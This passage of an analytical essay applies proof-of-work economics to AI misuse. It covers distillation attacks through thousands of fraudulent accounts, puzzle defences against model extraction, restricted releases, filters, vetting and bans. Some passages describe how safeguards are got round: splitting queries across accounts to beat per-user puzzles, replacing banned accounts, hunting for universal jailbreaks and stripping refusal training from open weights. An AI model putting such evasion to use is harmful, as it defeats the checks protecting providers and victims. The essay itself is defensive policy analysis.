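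The other incident, reported in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), involved Cathedral, a security startup. Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

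Twelve hours of an AI agent's work is cheap compared with any plausible value of a frontier model, and the incident shows that K can be low for a developer's less protected systems. But the agents reached only office systems. How much higher K is for the weights is unknown, because nobody has published an estimate of what it would have cost to continue from there to the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

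Model extraction uses only the model's answers, so the copier doesn't need to break in. Developers use the same method, which they call distillation, to train smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Most sellers of frontier models don't allow competitors to distill their models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of copying from its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, each a question and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It did not publish the cost, so the last column assumes an average of 5,000 tokens per exchange at $10 per million tokens, or five cents per exchange.

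| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it tried to copy | Cost at five cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | $7,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, computer vision | $170,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating software tools | $650,000 |

The total comes to about $830,000, roughly 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Long coding tasks can use far more tokens, and at an average of 50,000 per exchange the total would be $8.3 million. Even that is small beside the cost of a frontier model, but it leaves out what the three companies spent training the models that learned from the answers. Anthropic notes that training on this scale takes advanced chips. Extraction therefore saves only part of the cost of developing a model, perhaps mostly research and the collection of good examples.

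Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' questions with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts, a number that a busy programmer might also reach.

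The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accuses. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, based on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this. It also uses the findings to argue for the restrictions on chip exports to China that it has long supported. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic did not measure how much the copied answers had improved anyone's model, so the value of the copying, V, is unknown.

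Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved almost half of its questions to that model within 24 hours. Unlike someone who has stolen a model's weights, a company copying models this way has to keep paying to keep up, but it can start copying each new model as soon as that model goes on sale.

If the answers saved the three companies $20 million in total, the provider would have to charge every customer about $1.21 per exchange instead of five cents, or 24 times as much, to make the copying unprofitable. Pricing each answer by how useful it is to a copier would burden other customers less.

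### Puzzles that depend on the question

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes users solve a Hashcash puzzle before they can read an answer. The puzzle gets harder as their questions reveal more about the model.

To measure how much a question reveals, the owner trains extra models, called teachers, on the original training data. The teachers vote on the answer to each question. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals less about the data that any one of them learned from than if they are divided. A standard method from privacy research turns the votes into a number called the privacy cost.

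The system then sets the puzzle in three steps:

1. It adds up the privacy cost of all the user's questions so far.
2. It subtracts the total expected from an ordinary user who has asked the same number of questions. The size of the difference is x.
3. It calculates how long the puzzle should take from the formula aˣ, and chooses the number of leading zero bits that takes an average computer about that long.

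Dziedzic and colleagues set a at 1.0075, so the time needed to solve the puzzle doubles with every 93 units by which a user's total differs from the expected one. The answers stay as accurate as before, unlike in defences that deliberately make them less precise.

The researchers tested the design on small models that recognise handwritten digits, house numbers and objects in photographs. They compared ordinary users, who asked about typical images, with several kinds of copier. The table shows how many times longer it took to get all the answers with the puzzles than without them.

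| Who is asking | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Copier with typical images | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Copier with images of other things | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| Copier with computer-generated images | 19 | 5 | 9 |

The increase for generated images looks modest only because that method already needed millions of questions. Copying the photograph model this way took 34 days with puzzles and less than four days without them.

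The defence hardly affected copiers who used typical images, because their questions looked like everybody else's. These copiers also made the best copies. With 8,000 questions, their copy of the photograph model reached 91.7% accuracy, close to the original's 95.6%. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that a copier might not be able to collect such images. That may be true for a specialised medical model, for instance, but a company copying a general-purpose language model can easily find realistic questions.

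The researchers also tested copiers who knew about the defence and chose questions that would reveal as little as possible. Their questions did reveal less, but in most cases their copies were also less accurate.

### A well-funded copier with many accounts

The slowdowns look less impressive in dollars. The 289-fold increase brought the total time to just under six hours. If a processor core rents for five cents an hour, that run would cost about 30 cents, and the 34-day copy would cost about $41. These amounts may discourage a student but are unlikely to discourage a company.

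A defence against copying on the scale that Anthropic described would need much harder puzzles. To raise the cost of an exchange from five cents to $1.21, each puzzle would have to take about 23 hours of one core's time. Ordinary users would not tolerate that, so the system would have to identify the copiers' questions almost perfectly. A company that already charges for its model could instead add $1.16 to the bill for those questions, without wasting any computation on puzzles.

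Measuring how much each question reveals would also be much harder with a frontier model. Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 to 250 teachers, each a small model that chose one of ten labels. A frontier model writes long answers, and running dozens of teachers alongside it for every question could cost more than the copying does.

Using many accounts weakens the defence further, because the system keeps a separate total for each user. Suppose a copier's questions would exceed the expected total by 930 units on one account. By the end, each puzzle would take about 1,000 times as long as an ordinary user's. If the copier divides the questions evenly among ten accounts, each exceeds its expected total by only 93 units, and its puzzles end up taking about twice as long as an ordinary user's. Opening more accounts is especially worthwhile because puzzle time rises so steeply with each account's excess.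 The network that Anthropic described had 20,000 accounts.

Dziedzic and colleagues anticipated this problem. They suggested setting the proof-of-work difficulty from each question alone, so that a question would require the same computation from any account, but left the idea for future work. This would work against questions that are unusual in themselves. Anthropic's example of a copier's question, however, is a request for careful, well-reasoned data analysis, which many honest customers also want. It looked suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Setting the difficulty one question at a time would either miss that pattern or require extra computation from every honest customer who wants similar analysis.

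## Where the comparison with proof of work fails

Bitcoin miners compete with an attacker for the same rewards, mostly own machines that have no other use, and earn coins that an attack might make worthless. Little of this applies to people who misuse AI. Most of the differences make computation a weaker barrier to AI misuse than to attacks on Bitcoin, though a few help defenders.

### Winning a share or passing a threshold

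Budish treats mining as a tournament for a fixed prize, in which only a miner's share of the total computing power matters. But someone who uses AI to break into a company succeeds if the model can find and exploit a weakness in the company's defences, however much computing power other people buy.

This lets much smaller attackers succeed, but it also gives each defender more control. A blockchain's entire computing power protects every payment, large or small, which Budish compares to posting as many guards outside a local bank branch as outside Fort Knox, where the United States stores gold. Each target of an AI-assisted attack has its own threshold, so a bank can spend more on defence than a bakery, and a company can make itself harder to rob by repairing a flaw, without anyone else spending more.

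Victims of a double spend can also counterattack. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff et al., 2020) analyses this as a war of attrition, in which each side keeps paying in the hope that the other gives up first. Someone defrauded with the help of an AI model cannot undo the fraud by buying more model tokens than the fraudster did.

Eyal and Sirer's selfish-mining formula also depends on miners competing for blocks, because it calculates a pool's share of them, so it has no direct counterpart in AI. A fraudster who controlled 35% of the world's AI computation would not be entitled to 35% of any reward, and would take no more money if other customers' tokens were wasted.

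The comparison still holds loosely, in that selfish miners can profit while spending less than Bitcoin's designers thought necessary, and AI-assisted attackers can cut their spending by choosing targets well. Xiao, Killian and colleagues applied four simple filters before paying for their scan of smart contracts. The table shows what the scan would have cost after each filter, at GPT-5's average of $1.22 per contract.

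| Contracts that remain | Number | Cost of scanning them |
|---|---|---|
| All those added in six months | 9,437,874 | $11.5 million |
| Standard kind of token | 73,542 | $89,700 |
| Traded in September | 39,000 | $47,600 |
| Published source code | 23,500 | $28,700 |
| At least $1,000 available for trading | 2,849 | $3,476 |

The scan's revenue was $3,694. Only the last row is profitable, unless the discarded contracts held much more that could be stolen. Another filter that removed half the remaining contracts but kept those with the two flaws would have raised the profit from $218 to $1,956.

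The parallel with selfish mining is weak. Selfish miners gain from waste they impose on others, while a thief who filters out unpromising targets only reduces their own waste. Nobody has derived a threshold for such filtering like Eyal and Sirer's one third of mining power. Filtering also refutes no design assumption, because nobody set token prices to keep thieves out.

When several attackers look for the same flaws, as happened with both flaws in that scan, they compete in something like the mining tournament. If anyone can join, attackers should keep joining until their combined costs equal their combined takings, as honest miners do in Budish's equation. At $3,476 per scan, flaws worth $3,694 can support one attacker. At $348 per scan, they could support ten, each earning almost nothing on average. The contracts' owners would still lose $3,694, because the extra attackers only divide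 the takings. Competition between miners, by contrast, makes a blockchain more expensive to attack.

### What happens to the stolen money

Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, thought it very unlikely that a majority attacker could double-spend enough to recover the cost. People who feared that somebody might cancel their payments would stop accepting the coin, and its price would fall. Budish's model includes this effect. If the attack lowers the coin's price by a fraction Δ, a double spend that would have brought in V brings in only

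**V(1 − Δ)**

because the attacker keeps the dollars but recovers coins that are now worth less.

The attacks on smaller coins suggest that Kroll and colleagues overestimated Δ. Ethereum Classic lost about 12% of its value in the four weeks after the first attack of August 2020. A fall of that size would have reduced the $5.6 million double spend to about $4.9 million, still more than 25 times the estimated rent for the mining power.

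Δ is zero for most AI misuse. The victims are outsiders, such as a company that pays a ransom or a pensioner who trusts a fake investment adviser. The money they lose keeps its value after the crime, and the model works as well as before. Theft from smart contracts is a partial exception, because a thief who takes an obscure token has to sell it, and can sell only so much before the price collapses.

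The same difference helps defenders in another way. Kroll and colleagues describe a possible "death spiral", in which a falling coin price makes mining less profitable, some miners leave, attacks become cheaper, and confidence falls further. One successful attack can therefore weaken the protection of everyone who uses the coin. But when a thief uses AI to steal from one company, other companies don't become cheaper to attack unless they have the same flaw.

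### What the attacker stands to lose

Budish expects a Bitcoin attacker from outside the network to put $12.5 billion of machines at risk. A miner already in the network would need only about half as much, because switching sides also reduces the honest miners' combined computing power. Attackers of smaller coins could rent their computing power and risked no machines.

An AI customer is like the renter but has even less to lose. Someone who pays by the token can lose an account and any unused credit. Owning the hardware would not change much, because chips that run AI models have many legitimate buyers. If a thief spends $20 million on hardware to run a stolen model, the hardware keeps most of its value however the thief uses it, apart from ordinary ageing.

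Sellers could try to give customers something to lose by asking for a deposit, as Ethereum does. But misuse is harder to prove than cheating on Ethereum, where conflicting signatures are proof. A request to find flaws in a program doesn't prove misuse, because it may come from the program's owner.

### Whose spending sets the price

On a blockchain, honest miners' spending determines what an attack costs. Kroll and colleagues concluded that if mining also produced something useful to the miner, such as answers to valuable problems, miners would mine more until they were wasting as many resources as before.

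Suppose mining produced useful results worth 40 cents for every dollar spent. At a reward of $250,000 per block, miners would spend about $417,000 and recover $167,000. An attacker would have to spend more than $417,000 per block but would also recover 40%, so the net cost of the attack would not change. Only the wasted part of the spending deters attackers. Honest AI customers buy tokens because they expect the results to be worth more than the price, and an attacker doesn't have to match their spending anyway.

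Their spending may even make attacks cheaper, because it pays for the development of more efficient models and attracts rival sellers. In *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, Martindale (2026) linked that summer's fall in token prices to competition between models. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price firms paid for tokens had fallen 41% since March. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that paid use then rose 79% in one month while the average price fell 39%.

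A $5 million attack on Bitcoin would cost nearly $9 million if honest miners increased their spending by 79%. By contrast, an $85 attempt on a simulated company network would cost $52 if the November fall in AI prices applied equally to every model, though it probably did not. The average price is weighted by the number of tokens sold, so it falls whenever customers move to cheaper models, even if no seller cuts a price.

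Demand can also push costs up. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that token prices and the cost of renting graphics chips had moved in opposite directions during the year, and EconoTimes reported that chip rental prices rose in November. Attackers who rent chips to run an open-weight model therefore compete with honest users for them, much as a Bitcoin attacker would. They can avoid some of that competition by buying the same model's output from a company that runs it for many customers at once.

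### Attackers who want the damage

Besides attackers who want money, Kroll and colleagues considered one who wants to destroy the currency for some benefit outside it. They named this the Goldfinger attack, after the villain of a 1964 film who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold will be worth more. The attacker might be a government trying to stop illegal trade, a protest movement, or a speculator who has bet on a lower price.

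In 2013, Kroll and colleagues thought governments were the most plausible of the three. They doubted that protesters could raise the money, and it was not yet possible to place a large enough bet against Bitcoin. The second reason is weaker now, because the futures markets Budish describes run to tens of billions of dollars.

Their model has two players. Auric would gain A from destroying the currency, and Bond represents its users, who value it at B. Bond first chooses a mining reward C, which miners spend on computation. Auric then decides whether to spend slightly more than C on an attack. If A is less than B, Bond sets the reward equal to A and the currency survives. If A is greater than B, protecting the currency would cost Bond more than it is worth, so Auric destroys it.

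Bond may not know A, the value Auric places on the damage. Suppose the currency is worth $10 billion to its users, and A is equally likely to be anything from zero to $20 billion. Bond's best choice is then a reward of $5 billion, which gives the currency only a 25% chance of surviving. Kroll and colleagues add that Auric might not have to attack at all, since a credible threat could scare people away and start the death spiral.

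In AI, no defender both stands to lose heavily from an attack and can raise its price. A hospital that fears sabotage can't raise the price of tokens, and the companies that set the price would bear little of the damage. The attacker's problem is also easier than in proof of work, because he only has to pay for enough attempts.

An attacker with a budget M who pays C per attempt can make M/C attempts, so the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success becomes

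**1 − (1 − p)^(M/C)**

The table assumes that p, the chance of success per attempt, is 1%.

| Cost per attempt | Chance of success with $20,000 | Chance of success with $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $85 | 91% | Almost 100% |
| $170 | 69% | Almost 100% |
| $850 | 21% | Almost 100% |

A thief who would gain $5,000 from a success expects an average return of $50 per attempt, so even the lowest of these prices makes the attack unprofitable. A saboteur with $20,000 doesn't care about making a profit, so cost only limits the number of attempts, and the saboteur will probably succeed. A tenfold price rise would hinder the small group considerably, but it would also raise costs for every honest customer and make almost no difference to an attacker with $2 million.

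People have attacked computers without a financial motive for decades. Carlini and colleagues mention the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that its author wrote out of curiosity, and the hackers who in 1996 relabelled the US Department of Justice's website the "Department of Injustice". Other attackers want trade secrets or military intelligence. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their 2025 economic model, partly because states already had all the resources they needed. AI models have become far better at hacking since then, and may now help states too, but tokens remain a minor expense for a government.

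### When skill is scarcer than computation

Terrorists may have small budgets, but they don't necessarily lack computation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 that measured how much AI helped beginners with biology skills that someone could misuse. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks represented parts of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

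Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although chance could explain that difference. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

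The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, which would cost $14 at $10 per million. Doubling the price would have added $14 to a project that also took up to 156 hours of work in a fully equipped laboratory. People who used more tokens were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

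The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps beginners. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. But the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and obtain the materials.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews later evidence that points to a larger effect on work done at a computer. In one study of eight sets of such tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The paper also cites an argument that researchers have exaggerated the importance of hands-on skill.

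How much AI helps an attacker probably depends on who the attacker is. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and help with problems, but still to lack the skill to carry out the work. An organised group can combine that information with its members' skills and equipment, and an insider may already have access to a laboratory. Robots may also reduce the need for manual skill. In three laboratory tests that Chan and colleagues describe, a robot assembled DNA by following instructions an AI model had written. As such robots spread, lone attackers may be able to buy more of the skill they lack.

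## Identity checks, restricted release and punishment

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker modeled crime as an ordinary decision in which a would-be offender compares the expected gain with the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. This product is F in the profit condition.

Budish uses Becker's account to explain why a bank costs much less to protect than a blockchain. A bank robber has to overcome the guards and then police reinforcements, and also risks prison. Someone attacking Bitcoin has to overcome only the guards, so Bitcoin needs an enormous number of them. The same police can protect thousands of banks, as long as robbers don't attack them all at once. Courts cost even less, because a credible threat of punishment rarely has to be carried out.

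Reputation and collateral also protect more value than they cost to maintain each day. A firm that cheats its customers can lose a brand worth far more than it spent on advertising in the past day. Past spending on proof of work gives no such protection, since a blockchain is only as secure as the honest computing power running at that moment.

### A small chance of a large penalty

Suppose a fraudster spends $20 on tokens per attempt, and one attempt in fifty succeeds and brings in $5,000. Each attempt then brings in $100 on average, for an average profit of $80. The table compares price rises with penalties.

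| Change | Token cost | Expected penalty | Fraudster's expected profit | Extra token cost for an honest $20 job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| Price doubles | $40 | $0 | $60 | $20 |
| Price rises sixfold | $120 | $0 | −$20 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 penalty | $20 | $100 | −$20 | $0 |
| 1 in 100,000 chance of the same penalty | $20 | $1 | $79 | $0 |

The penalty could be a fine, or a prison sentence that the fraudster would pay $100,000 to avoid. If each attempt carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment, the risk over the 50 attempts needed for an average success is only about 5%, yet it deters the fraudster as well as a sixfold price rise does. If honest customers buy ten million such jobs a year, the price rise costs them $1 billion a year, whereas an investigation unit would cost them $20 million, or $2 per job.

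In the last row, anonymity means that investigators can seldom connect an attempt to a person, so the same penalty reduces the profit by only $1. The penalty would have to exceed $8 million to deter the fraudster, and few fraudsters could pay that much.

Courts also have little power over foreign governments. Budish uses the analogy of a country considering an invasion, which has to expect military reinforcements and perhaps a counterattack. For a state that uses AI to attack another, F therefore depends mostly on how the other state might retaliate.

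### Project Glasswing

Restricted release, in which a developer refuses to sell a dangerous capability, can also protect people without threatening anyone. It keeps p, the chance of success, close to zero for attackers who need that model and can't get it.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues said this would let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. They expected such models to favour defenders eventually, but thought attackers might benefit first if developers released them carelessly. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had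 to meet security requirements before it could use the model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that most partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

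Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. The table shows the status, as of 22 May, of the flaws the model rated as serious.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects, including some unchecked | 530 |
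| Fixed | 75 |

If the unchecked findings are as reliable as the checked ones, the projects contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws and had fixed about 2% of them. An attacker with an equally good model could still have exploited the rest. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The fixes were counted early, though, since projects normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

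The backlog remained in the autumn, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings of all kinds, fewer than a tenth had reached the software's maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone can check the ledger. It does not seem to include fixes that partners made in their own code, since Mozilla's 271 alone would exceed the 202 listed.

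In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Even if he is right about finding flaws, exploiting them is a separate skill, and no other model in Anthropic's June test could turn a Windows update into a complete exploit.

Defenders had between four and seven months before the restriction lost most of its value. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this kind of head start a "defender's window". In August, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. In November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found to be about as good as Mythos Preview's June successor on three new simulated networks. Neither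 model could complete AISI's hardest network. So few of the open-source flaws had been repaired that having more people to check and fix them would have helped more than a longer window.

Restricted release also shuts out honest users. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best available security tools, but by June it had invited about 200. Admitting more members makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 40% with 50 members and 87% with 200. A leak may already have happened. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

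### Filters for the public, exceptions for the vetted

In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model of the same class. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has filters, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems intended to copy the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 is the same model without the hacking filters, and at first only Glasswing members could use it.

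The filters lower p for a criminal who buys Fable 5. Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the filters. Outside testers then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the filters on almost any request. They found none, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out such methods completely, but it wants to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice before anyone uses them widely. In the fraud example, a filter that cut the success rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 would make each success more expensive, because the fraudster would need ten times as many attempts. If each attempt carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment, the risk per success would also rise, from about 5% to 39%.

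The filters deny some answers to honest customers. They interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but at launch they caught most requests about biology and chemistry, so Fable 5 was much less useful to biologists than to novelists. Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, for safety purposes only.

Vetting reduces this burden for people with a good reason to ask. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which began in May, lets security professionals use its models without some of the filters. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with three levels:

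| Access | Who it is for | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals of defensive work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialists, such as those who test companies' defences by attacking them with permission | Fewest refusals, with stronger identity checks and more monitoring |

Even vetted users can't use the models to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. Individuals at the most permissive level have also needed extra login protection since June. The restrictions can hinder defenders who have not been through the checks, who may be refused a test exploit they want for confirming that a repair works.

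GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests, and was little more capable. By November, vetting also controlled access to a more capable model. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new security model beats GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra does not refuse, and that only a limited number of customers could use it at first. OpenAI said its work had uncovered at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and produced exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, and that the software's owners had fixed all of these flaws.

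These results show that vetted access helps defenders. They are weaker evidence of its effect on criminals, because OpenAI's announcements give no figures for how many applicants fail the checks or how often approved users misuse the models.

Vetting should still deter people who pass it, because the provider knows who they are, which raises the chance of punishment, and because their access works like Budish's collateral. If misuse carries a 5% chance of a one-year ban, a security firm that earns $200,000 a year from work that needs the model loses $10,000 on average by misusing it, while an anonymous customer with a $60 subscription loses $3. The login requirements matter because an intruder who takes over the firm's account risks neither sum.

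Vetted users give up some privacy. Johnson reports that in late October OpenAI told members of one programme that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI then clarified that members could still keep their work out of model training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

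### Monitoring and bans

A provider can also watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible. If a new account costs A to set up and survives n harmful attempts on average, bans add

**A/n to the cost of each attempt**

A $60 account that lasts 100 attempts adds 60 cents to the cost of each attempt. If identity checks raised the cost of another account to $2,000 and better monitoring caught it after ten attempts, it would add $200 per attempt, more than enough to stop the fraudster who makes $80 per attempt. Monitoring may also interrupt an attack before it succeeds, which lowers p, and its records can help the police, which raises F.

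Finding a few criminals among many customers is difficult. Suppose filters interrupt 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the filters catch every malicious session, only one alarm in 500 is real, so a provider that closed accounts after a single alarm would mostly ban honest customers. Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days partly to find attacks that are visible only across many requests and to reduce false alarms.

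The cases in earlier sections suggest that bans often come late or do little. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 had stolen data from at least 17 organisations by the time Anthropic disclosed the case, and the network that resold access to Claude replaced each account that Anthropic closed. However, these are known failures, and a customer who gave up after one ban would go unnoticed.

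When access is stolen or resold, the name on the account belongs to someone else, and with open weights there is no account to watch or close. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem, because people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily, as UK AISI points out. UK AISI and CAISI did not need to reverse it in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting to develop exploits.

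### Checking who rents the computers

Most people who run a large open-weight model have to rent the hardware, so the company that owns it could check their identity. This would raise F for anyone who rents under their own name. Investigators could trace an attack to a person afterwards, though the check would not reveal what the customer does with the model.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not made the rule final by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement, so there was no record of how well it worked. Such a rule would miss people who own their hardware or rent it from companies outside American jurisdiction. Those renters would include many of the states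 and criminals that most worry the rule's supporters.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a government export-control order of 12 June 2026 required the company to keep foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need their own controls on users' nationality.

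For nearly three weeks, the order reduced p to zero for attackers who needed these two models, but it also stopped every honest customer's work with them. Nationality is also a crude sign of danger, because a nationality check would admit an American fraudster and exclude a Canadian hospital's security team.

### The case for charging as well

Charging for access can make the other measures work better. Suppose a provider has enough staff to investigate 100 suspicious sessions a day. If attackers can afford only 1,000 such sessions a day, each has a 10% chance of being investigated. If access is free and they start 100,000, the chance falls to 0.1%, and F falls with it. A price also limits saboteurs with small budgets, who would not be deterred by an attack being unprofitable.

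Payments also leave records, which investigators can sometimes trace to a person. Chainalysis traced scammers' payments to sellers of AI tools, at least as far as the accounts involved. Any payment creates such a record, so doubling the price doesn't make it more informative. If the payment came from a stolen account, the record leads to the victim of the theft.

But defenders also buy a lot of computation. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $3 million, and doubling the price would add another $3 million. NATO can afford this, but a volunteer with $1,000 to check a program could then search only half as much of it. A student or a small company in a poor country would face the same increase with less money, while the fraudster in the example would still make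 $60 per attempt.

Developers have recently lowered the cost of access. Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview and relied on filters and vetting to keep criminals from using its hacking capabilities. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered defenders $1 billion in credits in September, with those who could not afford its security service in mind. At $10 per million tokens, the credits would buy 100 trillion tokens, or 50 trillion if the price doubled.

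A provider could set a high public price and give credits to approved defenders, so that attackers would pay more and defenders would not. The credits would have to go to the right people, and poorer customers with no connection to security would still pay the full price. Liu and Camp's easier email puzzles also had to go to the right people, who were selected using a spam filter.
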